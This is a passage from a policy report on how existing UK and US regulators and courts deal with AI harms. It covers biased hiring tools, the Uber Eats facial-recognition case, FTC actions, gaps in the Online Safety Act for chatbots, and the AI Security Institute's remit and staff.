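| 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.83 | Less than 1 time in 10,000 |

The last column comes from handing out the same total number of passes at random. With ten applicants of each sex, a tool that ignored sex would produce a gap this wide most of the time. With a thousand of each, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, yet the tool passes the four-fifths guideline. An AI tool can screen thousands of people in a week, so the statistical evidence about it may be much stronger than anything a claimant could gather about one human manager.

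In October 2026 the EEOC submitted a rule for White House review that would withdraw the guideline, part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. But liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026), so private plaintiffs could still sue. British law has never had a numerical threshold, so a tribunal would decide whether 40 against 60 amounts to a "particular disadvantage", and would very probably find that it does.

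The retailer then has to justify the gap. Its aim, hiring people who will do the job well, is plainly legitimate, so the argument would be about whether this tool is a proportionate way to pursue it. The retailer would need evidence that the people the tool ranks highly do better work in its shops, perhaps by comparing the rankings with supervisors' later ratings. That evidence is always partial, because the retailer never sees how the people it rejected would have done. The retailer would also need a reason for counting employment gaps. If 50 women passed when it ran the tool without that factor, and the new hires were just as good, the original version would be hard to defend.

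The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) told employers that they could be liable for a discriminatory selection tool even if an outside vendor had designed it. The EEOC has since deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but the deletion does not change Title VII itself.

To prove the case, a regulator would have to obtain at least:

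- a list of everyone the tool assessed in the period, with their sex and their result, including those it rejected;
- the settings in use at the time, such as the pass mark and the description of a good candidate, since a later version may behave differently;
- any study the retailer or supplier made of whether rankings predict performance;
- records of the alternatives they considered.

None of this requires access to the model's weights. But the retailer may never have recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and no general law in Great Britain makes private employers do so. American employers have had to keep data that allow analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity, a duty the EEOC also proposes to drop. The EHRC also cannot formally investigate an employer unless it already suspects an unlawful act. It can demand documents once an investigation is open, but applicants who suspect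 nothing may never give it grounds to open one.

The retailer is the easiest firm to sue but may not be the most culpable. An American case is testing whether the company that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The court let the age claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants in 2025, according to HR Dive. Workday argued in January 2026 that job applicants could not bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. The judge disagreed, and in July refused to let the company appeal before the end of the case (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). So far the rulings establish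 only that the claim is arguable.

### The Uber Eats courier

The best-known British case shows how little access a claimant can have to the evidence. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, started delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. To get work he had to use the company's app, which periodically required a selfie. Microsoft software or human reviewers compared it with his profile photograph. On 30 April 2021 Uber emailed him that it had suspended him permanently for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, he received another message saying he had failed a facial recognition check. Manjang replied that the algorithm looked racist and asked for a person to compare the photographs. Support staff upheld the suspension, citing "continued mismatches".

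In October 2021 he brought a tribunal claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (punishing someone for complaining of discrimination). Uber had restored his access two weeks earlier without telling him. The EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped pay for the case.

Uber argued that facial recognition software had nothing to do with Manjang's suspension. According to Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022), the company's log showed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. Manjang had chosen verification by computer for 36 of them and passed all 36. He failed only once, in December 2020, when human reviewers decided that a selfie did not match. Uber later looked at the photograph again and concluded that it was dark but probably showed him. Uber said it suspended him after four attempts to log in at times and places that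 suggested two people were using the account. Manjang's lawyers replied that the log omitted selfies the app had made him retake.

The usual account, that software failed to recognise a Black man's face, may be wrong about why Manjang lost access to Uber Eats. After the settlement, an Uber spokesperson still denied that automated facial verification was the reason, according to The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*.

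Manjang could hardly have known this when he sued, because Uber had given him different reasons. A claimant alleging indirect discrimination must identify the practice that harmed him, and Manjang had identified the one Uber told him about. Uber then asked the tribunal to throw out the claim as factually mistaken. The judge refused to do so before full disclosure of documents, calling Uber's log "only one piece of the puzzle", and let Manjang argue in the alternative that the human checks were discriminatory.

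*Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (Employment Tribunals, 2023) records that Uber later disclosed an internal rule, called McFly, under which four suspicious log-ins plus one earlier failed identity check triggered deactivation. On Uber's own account, then, a face check that probably went wrong did contribute to Manjang losing his work, but a person had done that check five months earlier, and an automatic rule turned it into a suspension. Neither testing the Microsoft software nor reviewing the human checkers would have revealed this on its own.

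By September 2023 the papers for a preliminary hearing ran to 847 pages, and the tribunal had set aside 17 days for a final hearing in November 2024. Uber settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, without admitting liability, so no tribunal ruled on whether Uber's checks failed Black couriers more often than white ones. In February 2022, Manjang's lawyers had asked Uber for pass rates, the ethnic makeup of the review team and details of its training, and Uber had replied that it had no duty to disclose this information at that stage. According to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, Uber also never fully explained how it came to restore his access.

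A courier without outside support would probably have dropped the claim. *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a talk by an EHRC solicitor (Ali-Adib, 2025), explained why such cases are rare in Britain. Claimants may need data scientists to examine the tool, and several companies in different countries may have supplied parts of it. A large defendant can keep raising legal points until the claimant runs out of money. Employment tribunals also don't normally order the loser to pay the winner's costs, so a successful claimant may spend more than the award. The EHRC supported this courier's claim, but it cannot fund every courier's.

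### Privacy: duties before and after the decision

Data protection law applies earlier than discrimination law because it places duties on a firm before anyone has suffered harm. It also covers more firms. William Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO's remit extends to personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, from the training of a model to the app on a phone.

Before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk, a firm must write a data protection impact assessment. The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks to people and set out how the firm will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the firm must consult the ICO. The retailer would have to consider, before buying the hiring tool, whether its ranking could treat women unfairly. The ICO can ask for the assessment later, and a missing or careless one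 is itself a breach, which is much easier to prove than discrimination.

The ICO used this duty against Snap over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to users, including children aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, several months after millions of people had started using the chatbot, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

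Other safeguards apply when firms automate decisions about people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened these rules, and all its data protection provisions were in force by June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). Firms used to need one of a few grounds, such as explicit consent, before fully automating a significant decision about someone. They now have much more freedom, except with sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But they must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide a human who can intervene.

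These rights arise only if no human had a meaningful part in the decision. Uber's arguments in the Manjang case show how a firm might claim that a human did. It told the tribunal that the McFly rule was not fully automated, because humans had reviewed the earlier photograph or couriers could have chosen human review. The judge still described the deactivation as automated. A retailer could make a similar argument by having a manager click "approve" on the tool's list, and the ICO would have to find out whether the manager ever changed anything.

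The right to see one's own data also helps people gather evidence for other kinds of claims. Manjang wrote to Uber in October 2022 with detailed questions about his deactivation. Uber took nearly seven months to reply, but its reply contained some of the clearest information about what had triggered his checks.

The ICO's new power to demand technical reports could shorten this process. Under an assessment notice, the ICO can make an organisation commission and pay for a report to assist an investigation (the government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*). An "approved person" must write the report (Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform*, 2025). The power took effect on 5 February 2026 (Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*). The ICO can also now compel people to attend interviews.

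In the hiring example, the ICO could require the software company to pay an expert to run matched applications through the tool, differing only in whether the applicant had taken a career break, and report how the rankings changed. That would move the cost and the technical work from the regulator to the firm, and it might produce in weeks what Manjang's lawyers sought for two years. But because the firm pays the expert, a great deal depends on whom the ICO approves and what questions it sets, and the ICO also has to know enough to judge the answers.

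The ICO has audited companies that develop and supply recruitment tools, with their consent. It found that some tools let recruiters filter applicants by protected characteristics, and that some inferred gender or ethnicity without the applicant knowing, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. Several suppliers had also wrongly called themselves processors, meaning firms that only follow a client's instructions on using data. The law treats a firm that decides why and how to use the data as a controller, which has many more duties. The ICO made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. In Britain, this is the closest existing law has come to reaching the software companies that supply employers, and it did so through privacy law rather than equality law.

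Firms outside the country are harder for regulators to reach. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, £7.5 million. Clearview persuaded a tribunal in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The ICO won on appeal in October 2025, and in December Clearview got permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

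### Consumers: unfair and deceptive conduct

The FTC's main power over AI comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that Congress passed in 1938. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the firm intended to mislead or injure anyone.

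The FTC brought an unfairness case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, which used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, and that errors were more likely in areas where most residents were Black or Asian. The system once generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops for a single person in its database. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, although one supplier had expressly declined in its contract to promise accuracy.

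Under the December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had built from them. Deleting algorithms is one of the few remedies in existing law that can remove what a system has learned. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology, and the company closed its last shops in October 2025.

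DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, issued in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service could replace a professional. The FTC didn't need to examine the model, because the company had no proof of what it advertised. Deception law works best in cases like this, where a company has made a claim that can be checked.

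The FTC had less success with Rytr, which sold a tool that could write detailed customer reviews from a few words. The FTC argued that the tool gave others the means to deceive, and a 2024 order barred Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews. A year later, under a new majority, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the original complaint had not shown that Rytr broke the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. A remedy that a regulator issues by agreement can therefore be undone when its leadership changes.

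In Britain the Competition and Markets Authority enforces a similar ban on unfair commercial practices. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court.

### Credit and insurance: giving reasons and checking outcomes

An American lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, usually within 30 days. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to state the principal reasons, such as too little income for the amount requested or missed payments on another loan. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

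The duty to give reasons for refusing credit has no exception for models that are hard to interpret. A lender whose model combines a thousand pieces of information must work out which counted most against the applicant. One common method replaces each piece with a typical value, recalculates the score, and reports the changes that would have raised it most. Different methods can give different answers for the same person, especially if several pieces of information overlap, so a lender may send a misleading notice in good faith. But the duty has a useful effect before any refusal, because a lender that cannot produce reasons has a legal problem with every application it turns down.

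The attorney general of Massachusetts has applied existing law to automated lending. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that it gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for their denials. One disputed factor in its model was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The settlement also required the company to test its models for unfair effects.

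Insurers have a narrower duty. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that refuses cover or charges more because of a consumer report must tell the customer and name the company that supplied the report, so that the customer can check it for mistakes. British lenders have a similar duty when they refuse credit based on a credit reference agency's data. These duties help customers when the data are wrong, but not much when a model draws a bad conclusion from correct data.

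The FCA's consumer duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm, offering fair value and giving information that people can understand. Firms must also monitor what happens to their customers, including whether some groups do worse than others, and act on what they find. An insurer that sets prices with AI is therefore supposed to have figures on how its customers fare before any of them proves unfairness, and the FCA can demand those figures. Under the FCA's rules on senior managers, a named person may also have to answer for the system, even if an outside company built it.

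In principle, the duty best addresses the problem Manjang faced, because the firm has to collect the evidence, but nobody knows how it would work on a disputed AI system. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the duty, and according to Bird & Bird, the FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI by early 2026.

### Orders, precedents and context

Existing regulators and courts have several powers that no safety institute has, most obviously the power to make a firm comply. They can order a pharmacy to switch off its cameras, for example, or a lender to compensate applicants. The orders do not have to concern AI as such. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI service for making fake nude images, for not checking its users' ages. That duty applies to pornography however the images are made.

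A court ruling can also settle a question for people who were not part of the case. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had trialled live facial recognition without doing enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider equality in their decisions. According to Ali-Adib's summary, the court held that they cannot escape this duty by pleading a lack of information, running only a trial, or relying on a manufacturer's assurances. If the manufacturer won't share its data, the public body must satisfy itself by other means.

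This is probably the most useful British ruling on AI so far, because it gives every council, hospital and police force a reason to demand evidence before buying, and gives suppliers who want public contracts a reason to produce it. The Home Office's 2025 findings on police face-matching software suggest that this has not happened everywhere. The duty applies only to public functions, so an ordinary retailer buying a recruitment tool does not have it.

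Finally, the main argument for leaving AI to existing regulators is that they know the context in which it is used, and this knowledge can expose faults that testing would miss. Stephenson gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an example from the tax authority, HMRC, which used an automated check to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not permanently left. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned by land through the Republic of Ireland, so the travel data showed a departure but no return. Someone who knew how people travel home to Belfast would have seen the problem quickly. Context matters for the hiring tool too, because judging whether a career break predicts anything about working in a shop requires knowledge of shop work.

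Precedent is the scarcest of these strengths. Uber, Rite Aid, DoNotPay, iTutorGroup and Earnest all settled, so their customers, workers or applicants got some relief, but no judge decided how the law applies to the systems involved. Mobley's case against Workday could produce such a decision in the United States, but in July 2026, more than three years after he filed it, it had not reached trial.

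## Harms that no regulator covers

The couriers, shoppers and loan applicants who got some relief under existing law did so because a rule applied to what the company had done and someone could enforce it. A coverage gap is a harm that no body has the legal power to prevent or remedy. A harm is covered if a regulator or court has jurisdiction over the organisation that caused it, the organisation broke a rule, and someone can order a step that would stop or repair the harm. If all three conditions hold and a regulator still does nothing, the harm is covered, and the problem is the regulator's capacity or willingness to act.

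These conditions apply to each harm separately, because one product can cause several harms. The ICO could question Snap about how its chatbot used children's data, but data protection law does little about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

Evidence to Parliament in 2026 points to four kinds of gap:

- **Scope.** A law lists the services or conduct it covers, and the harm comes from something that is not on the list.
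- **Position in the supply chain.** The company that could have prevented the harm has no duty to do so, because the law puts the duty on its customer.
- **Field.** The harm happens in an area of life, such as social security, that has no strong regulator of its own.
- **Remedy.** The victim has a right but no realistic way of using it, and nobody has to act on the victim's behalf.

Gaps of scope and position fit the strict definition well, but gaps of field and remedy fit it only partly, because some regulator or court usually has a little power over the harms involved.

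### Chatbots and lawful falsehoods

Britain's clearest gap in scope is in the Online Safety Act. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February that Ofcom can act only if the service is of a type the Act regulates, such as a search service, and the harm is on the Act's list (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). That list broadly covers illegal content and legal content that is harmful to children.

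Suppose a 14-year-old asks two chatbots about ways of hurting herself. One searches several websites before it answers, so it counts as a search service and its provider has duties to protect children. The other answers from its model alone and has no feature for sharing conversations, so Ofcom has no power over it, even if its answer is more harmful.

Narayan had called this gap a theoretical possibility. A week later, two other ministers wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI and that services of the second type "remain unregulated".

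The government asked for a power to create a duty for these chatbots later by regulations, rather than writing one into the Crime and Policing Bill. Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's safety online, told the Lords on 18 March that this "very broad power is not matched by substance", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She pointed out that the secretary of state could choose whether to use it.

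The bill became law on 29 April 2026, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported. A new section, 216A, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. Seven months later, the gap that Narayan said ministers had acted on was still open, as Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* described some chatbots as outside the regime and said the government planned duties for their providers.

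Ofcom's survey gives some idea of how many people this could affect. In August and September 2026, 81% of children aged 8 to 17 said they had used a chatbot in the past six months, and 9% of those users, or about 7% of all children that age, had turned to one for company. Among adult users, 12% had talked to an AI character, and half of them felt emotionally connected to it. The survey does not show how many of these people were using a chatbot that Ofcom cannot regulate.

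Section 216A will leave part of the gap open even when ministers use it. Stephenson Harwood describes the power as covering illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist the Online Safety Act's priority offences. Ofcom's concerns about companion chatbots include eating disorder content and designs that encourage overuse, much of which is legal. Social media companies already have to protect children from eating disorder content, but a chatbot provider regulated only through section 216A would not. The government's plans to ban under-18s from sexualised chatbots and make chatbots impose breaks on children would address some of these concerns.

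According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act creates an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The offence allows prosecution after the event, but it does not let Ofcom ask a company what it has done to make its chatbot safer.

Peter Swallow, an MP on the committee, asked Breeze whether Ofcom could act against false AI-generated content that causes real harm. Breeze said that Parliament had explicitly chosen to leave harmful but legal content out of the Act, except where it harms children, and that he knew of no British organisation that regulated such content.

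One exception is the offence of foreign interference, but Ofcom needs reasonable grounds to trace the content to a foreign actor. Suppose someone generates a video of a riot that never happened, and thousands of people share it because they believe it. Platforms have duties to deal with the video if a foreign state made it to interfere in British politics, but probably not if a British teenager made it as a joke. The European Union's Digital Services Act does include provisions on disinformation, and Breeze said that some international companies were taking action because of them. British users may therefore get a little protection from the Act, although it does not apply to them.

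This gap may not need filling. A regulator with power over lawful speech between adults could itself do harm, and Parliament had the option of granting that power. The gap in coverage of stand-alone chatbots looks more like an accident of how the Act defines a service, so it is better evidence against relying on existing law.

### The companies behind the deployer

If a retailer's recruitment tool marks down women, a rejected applicant can bring a claim against the retailer. It is much less clear that anyone can hold the software company or the developer of the underlying model responsible for the fault. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) announces the committee's September report and its finding that British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at deployment, which leaves responsibility with users rather than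 designers.

Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes gaps in existing law. The Equality Act binds employers and organisations that serve the public, but does not cover one business selling to another. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, but private companies do nearly all AI development. Strict liability, which lets a victim win without proving carelessness, covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and then only for some kinds of harm. It might help someone injured by a faulty robot, but not someone rejected by a website.

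Under a small exception in the Equality Act, a supplier can be liable for knowingly helping an employer to discriminate. But a software company that never tested its tool for bias can truthfully say that it did not know.

Contracts can shift the cost of harm from developers to the businesses that use their tools. According to Mondaq, the committee found that developers may use terms that exclude their liability even when their own acts or omissions caused the harm. Suppose a tribunal orders a retailer with such a contract to compensate one applicant. The retailer cannot recover the money from the software company, so it pays and stops using the tool. The software company loses a customer, but the order does not bind it, and it can keep selling the same tool to other businesses.

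None of the three regulators that testified in February could refuse a new AI product before its release. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) from 25 February, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a system if they found serious risks upstream. He named the legal conditions on automated decisions, which govern how an organisation uses a system, not whether a developer may release it. He said most other regimes check compliance afterwards. But he mentioned one duty that falls directly on developers, a distinct criminal liability for models that can create child sexual abuse material.

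The committee's finding that regulators cannot test AI before release is a little too broad. Software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may need an independent assessment before selling it. Data protection law also applies to suppliers, as the ICO's audits of recruitment software companies showed.

So the gap is narrower for the software company, which handles applicants' data, than for the developer of the general-purpose model. Malcolm, the ICO's witness, accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models", the general-purpose models on which other companies build. He also said that with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it is often hard to see where in the supply chain a decision happens, or even whether it happens in the UK. A regulator that cannot tell who made a decision will have trouble establishing its jurisdiction,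 without which it cannot cover the harm.

### Benefits and work

Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said her staff can work with strong regulators in healthcare, but that social security is less well regulated. She gave the example of HMRC's child benefit check, which she said wrongly treated claimants as having left the country for good in 63% of cases.

A check can be wrong that often even if the data aren't especially bad, as some invented figures show. Suppose 100,000 claimants fly abroad in a year and 1,000 of them leave for good. The other 99,000 come home, but the travel records miss 1,700 of their returns, which is less than 2%. The check then flags 2,700 people, of whom 1,700 (63%) still live in the UK. Most of the flags are wrong because so few people emigrate that even a small share of missed returns outnumbers them. Testing the check on a sample of past cases would have revealed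 this before officials acted on the results.

Nobody outside HMRC was responsible for asking for that trial. Some law did apply. Data protection law requires accurate data, HMRC has to consider equality in its decisions, and claimants can appeal. But each of these tends to take effect after a mistake and address one aspect of it. Health service inspectors assess whether a service is good enough overall, but social security has no equivalent.

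In 2024 an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to spot possible benefit fraud turned out to produce discriminatory outcomes. Lord Murray of Blidworth, a committee member, told Narayan that the government learned of this only because campaign groups had challenged the system. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or a simple regression, but either could harm the people it flagged. He said the lesson was to enforce the standards that departments already have. The Government Digital Service shares such standards across government, along with a guide to using AI. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked what powers it had to enforce them, Narayan could not say and offered to write to her.

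Harms at work are harder to classify, because some parts of work have strong regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that AI had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. In *AI & Human Rights*, an article for the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) connect this example to workplace monitoring and to the difficulty of challenging a decision without knowing that AI influenced it.

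Suppose a warehouse uses software that times each worker and proposes warnings for the slowest. A conveyor belt breaks down, the software counts the idle time as slowness, and a man gets a written warning. Equality law would help him if the software treated older or disabled workers worse, but not if it was equally wrong about everyone. He might claim unfair dismissal if the firm later dismissed him, but not for the warning alone. Software that allocates tasks can harm him similarly by giving him the worst shifts, which may break no rule.

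The Health and Safety Executive could act if the pace of work injured the warehouse worker. The ICO could ask whether the employer's data were accurate and whether the employer had assessed the risks of monitoring, as it could with HMRC's travel records. But no British regulator decides whether he deserved the warning. This gap already existed when supervisors with stopwatches made such mistakes, but AI allows one faulty rule to produce warnings in every warehouse a company runs.

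### Rights without a remedy

Lord Murray asked Narayan whether people harmed by AI had sufficient means of redress. Narayan listed court claims for breach of contract or negligence, complaints to the ICO, employment claims, and reports to online platforms, with Ofcom taking up failures in a platform's systems. Ofcom can make a platform change its processes, but that does not compensate someone for harm they have already suffered.

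Every route depends on the person knowing that something happened. The duty to tell people about a significant automated decision does not apply if a human had a meaningful part in it, so a retailer whose manager approves each ranking may tell applicants nothing without breaching a duty that a regulator could enforce. The Joint Committee found that a person's mere presence in the process is not meaningful involvement. If the law adopted that view, more people would learn that a machine had assessed them.

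Even for decisions that carry the duty, it is unclear whether anyone checks that it is met. Murray asked Narayan how the government monitored the safeguards on automated decisions, including the rights to meaningful information and to contest the result. Narayan said the question was outside his understanding and promised to write to the committee.

Cost is the other obstacle. Manjang needed outside money to sue Uber, and Stephenson said it had been very difficult for Manjang to find out about any way to seek redress without going to court. Someone who loses one interview to a biased tool would have less financial reason to sue than Manjang, whose livelihood was at stake. The total harm may be large if the tool treats 10,000 applicants this way, but outside competition law, British courts rarely let one person sue on behalf of everyone affected. Mobley is doing this with his age claim in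 the United States.

The missing duty to tell people that AI assessed them is a coverage gap. It also hides other failures, because people who don't know about the assessment don't complain, and regulators depend heavily on complaints to know where to look. A right that people cannot afford to use is not, strictly speaking, a coverage gap, because a tribunal has the power to remedy the harm.

### The missing gap analysis

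The Joint Committee concluded in September 2026 that the law on AI was "patchy and confused" and that no single body co-ordinated AI regulation, so people would suffer harm without redress. It also found that overlapping regulators left people unsure where to complain, according to Mondaq. The report contains 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, including one for a single oversight body (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions, which are useful for finding gaps but poor for measuring them, because people who think the law works well have less reason to write in.

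These findings conflict less than they seem to with the ICO's view that current law can cope with AI. Malcolm limited his claim to harms that arise from processing personal data, and his argument there is good. An unfair warning to a worker or a chatbot's dangerous advice may involve personal data, but the data are not what makes them harmful. Malcolm acknowledged some tension even within his field. For example, data protection law requires firms to collect as little personal data as possible, but collecting less can make a system more biased.

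Alex Sobel, an MP on the committee, asked Malcolm who regulates technology that claims to infer people's emotions from their faces or bodies. Malcolm answered only the other half of the question, which was about AI agents. Data protection law would apply to emotion inference about an identifiable person, but it is less clear whether anyone is responsible for checking that the technology works.

Narayan defended looking for gaps one harm at a time, rather than through the single cross-economy analysis that the predecessor of Onwurah's committee requested in 2023. He had never seen that analysis. He argued that the government regulates better when it can name the particular risk, and that it learns of risks from the public, campaign groups and regular reviews of each regulatory regime. His one example of this approach was online safety.

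His method has some advantages. An analysis of every sector would take a long time, AI would change while officials wrote it, and the result might not distinguish serious gaps from trivial ones. Bereaved parents who describe what happened to their children online, as some did to Narayan and the technology secretary, give Parliament a definite problem to solve.

But the chatbot case, his best example, does not show that the method is quick. ChatGPT was already widely used when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and some chatbots were still outside it three years later. The method is also worst at finding harms that the victims cannot see. Grieving parents know that something terrible happened and may suspect an online service. A job applicant whom an AI tool ranked 400th knows only that she didn't get an interview, so she is unlikely to bring her case to a minister. Harms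 like hers are the main reason for a systematic search, in which officials would review where organisations use AI and ask who could act if it went wrong.

Other work in progress would not cover these harms. The government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. According to a UK Parliament transcript from October 2025, one witness said the government had described the planned bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". According to a Society for Computers & Law summary, most of the ten weaknesses that the Commons business committee listed concern the development and release of high-risk models.

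Since July, Narayan has been minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and he attends cabinet, so he is better placed to commission an analysis than he was in February. The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), addressed to the prime minister and published on 1 December, complained that the reply had not appeared.

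### What a broader institute could have changed

None of this shows that AISI's narrow remit caused the gaps. The Equality Act dates from 2010 and Parliament fixed the scope of the Online Safety Act in 2023, both before AISI dropped bias from its remit in 2025. A fair test is to ask what would have happened in each case if AISI had kept its broad 2023 remit and had the staff to fulfil it, but still had no legal powers.

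The chatbot gap would probably look the same. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the government had identified it through work with Ofcom, and finding it required comparing the Act's definitions with how chatbots work, not a laboratory test. AISI already studies people's emotional bonds with chatbots, and Breeze said AISI's work on societal harms was very helpful to Ofcom, which has no powers over that upstream layer. More research might have shown how often unregulated chatbots give dangerous answers, which could have embarrassed ministers into moving faster, but it could not have put any duty on the providers. Lawful disinformation is an even clearer case, because everybody involved knew about the gap when Parliament chose to leave it.

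A broader institute would have helped most with faults in general-purpose models. If AISI tested unreleased models for bias and told developers what it found, some would probably fix the faults, as they do when AISI shows that a chatbot can explain how to make anthrax. That would prevent harm without a change in the law. However, it would depend on developers' goodwill and reach only those who give AISI access. The software company that turned the model into a recruitment tool does not give AISI access, and the bias may have come from the company's instructions to the model.

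A competent statistician with a sample of past cases could have found the fault in HMRC's check, without a frontier laboratory. An institute without legal powers might have closed this gap entirely, because ministers control the departments that use such systems and could have told them not to start using one until the institute had tested it. Ministers could have chosen any capable team in government to do the testing, so what was missing was the instruction. In a private warehouse, however, an institute would need the employer's permission to examine its monitoring software, and an employer with something to hide would refuse.

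Published test results could reduce the cost of bringing a claim. An independent figure for how often the Microsoft software failed people of different races would have given Manjang's lawyers a starting point, though it would not have fully explained his suspension. Such results would not help someone who never learned that a machine had made the decision.

An institute with a broader remit could have made some gaps harder to close. When Chakrabarti pressed Narayan on the lack of any prior approval for AI products, he pointed to AISI's testing before release. But AISI's research agenda covers neither recruitment tools nor benefit checks. If AISI examined them but could not stop anyone from using them, a minister would have a better answer to Chakrabarti and less reason to ask Parliament for the power she wanted.

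## Technical capacity: staff, money, access to models and test methods

Many AI harms fall within some regulator's powers but are difficult to find and prove. In February 2026 Sir Desmond Swayne, an MP on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC what would make AI easier to regulate, suggesting more money, expertise or powers. All three complained about the pace of change, but they differed on resources. Andrew Breeze said Ofcom had the resources to meet the challenge. William Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more resources, but worked within what it had. Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson called the EHRC's lack of resources a significant problem, and later said that capacity was a bigger difficulty than powers in dealing with biased AI.

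The capacity gap is much wider at some regulators than at others. It depends on how many of a regulator's staff understand AI, how much money it has, whether it can access the systems and records, and whether its methods can establish that a harm happened.

### Staff

Breeze told the committee that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, employed around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He did not make clear whether the 60 were among the 100. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 100 technical staff. Ofcom may therefore have more than half as many AI specialists as AISI has technical staff, which is surprising if one assumes that the state's AI expertise is concentrated at AISI.

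Ofcom's staff have much more to cover, though. Breeze estimated that the Online Safety Act alone covers about 150,000 services, or 2,500 for each AI specialist at Ofcom. Ofcom also regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post, while AISI concentrates on the models of a few large developers.

AISI's technical staff come from academia, safety organisations and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg opinion column carried by Mint. Its website lists a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that putting "security" in the name had probably helped AISI attract certain kinds of talent. That helps AISI study cyberattacks, but people drawn by security work may have little interest in checking loan decisions.

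Few regulators could afford a team of 60 specialists like Ofcom's. If each costs £100,000 a year, including pension and overheads, the team would cost £6 million a year, more than a third of the EHRC's total spending.

### Money

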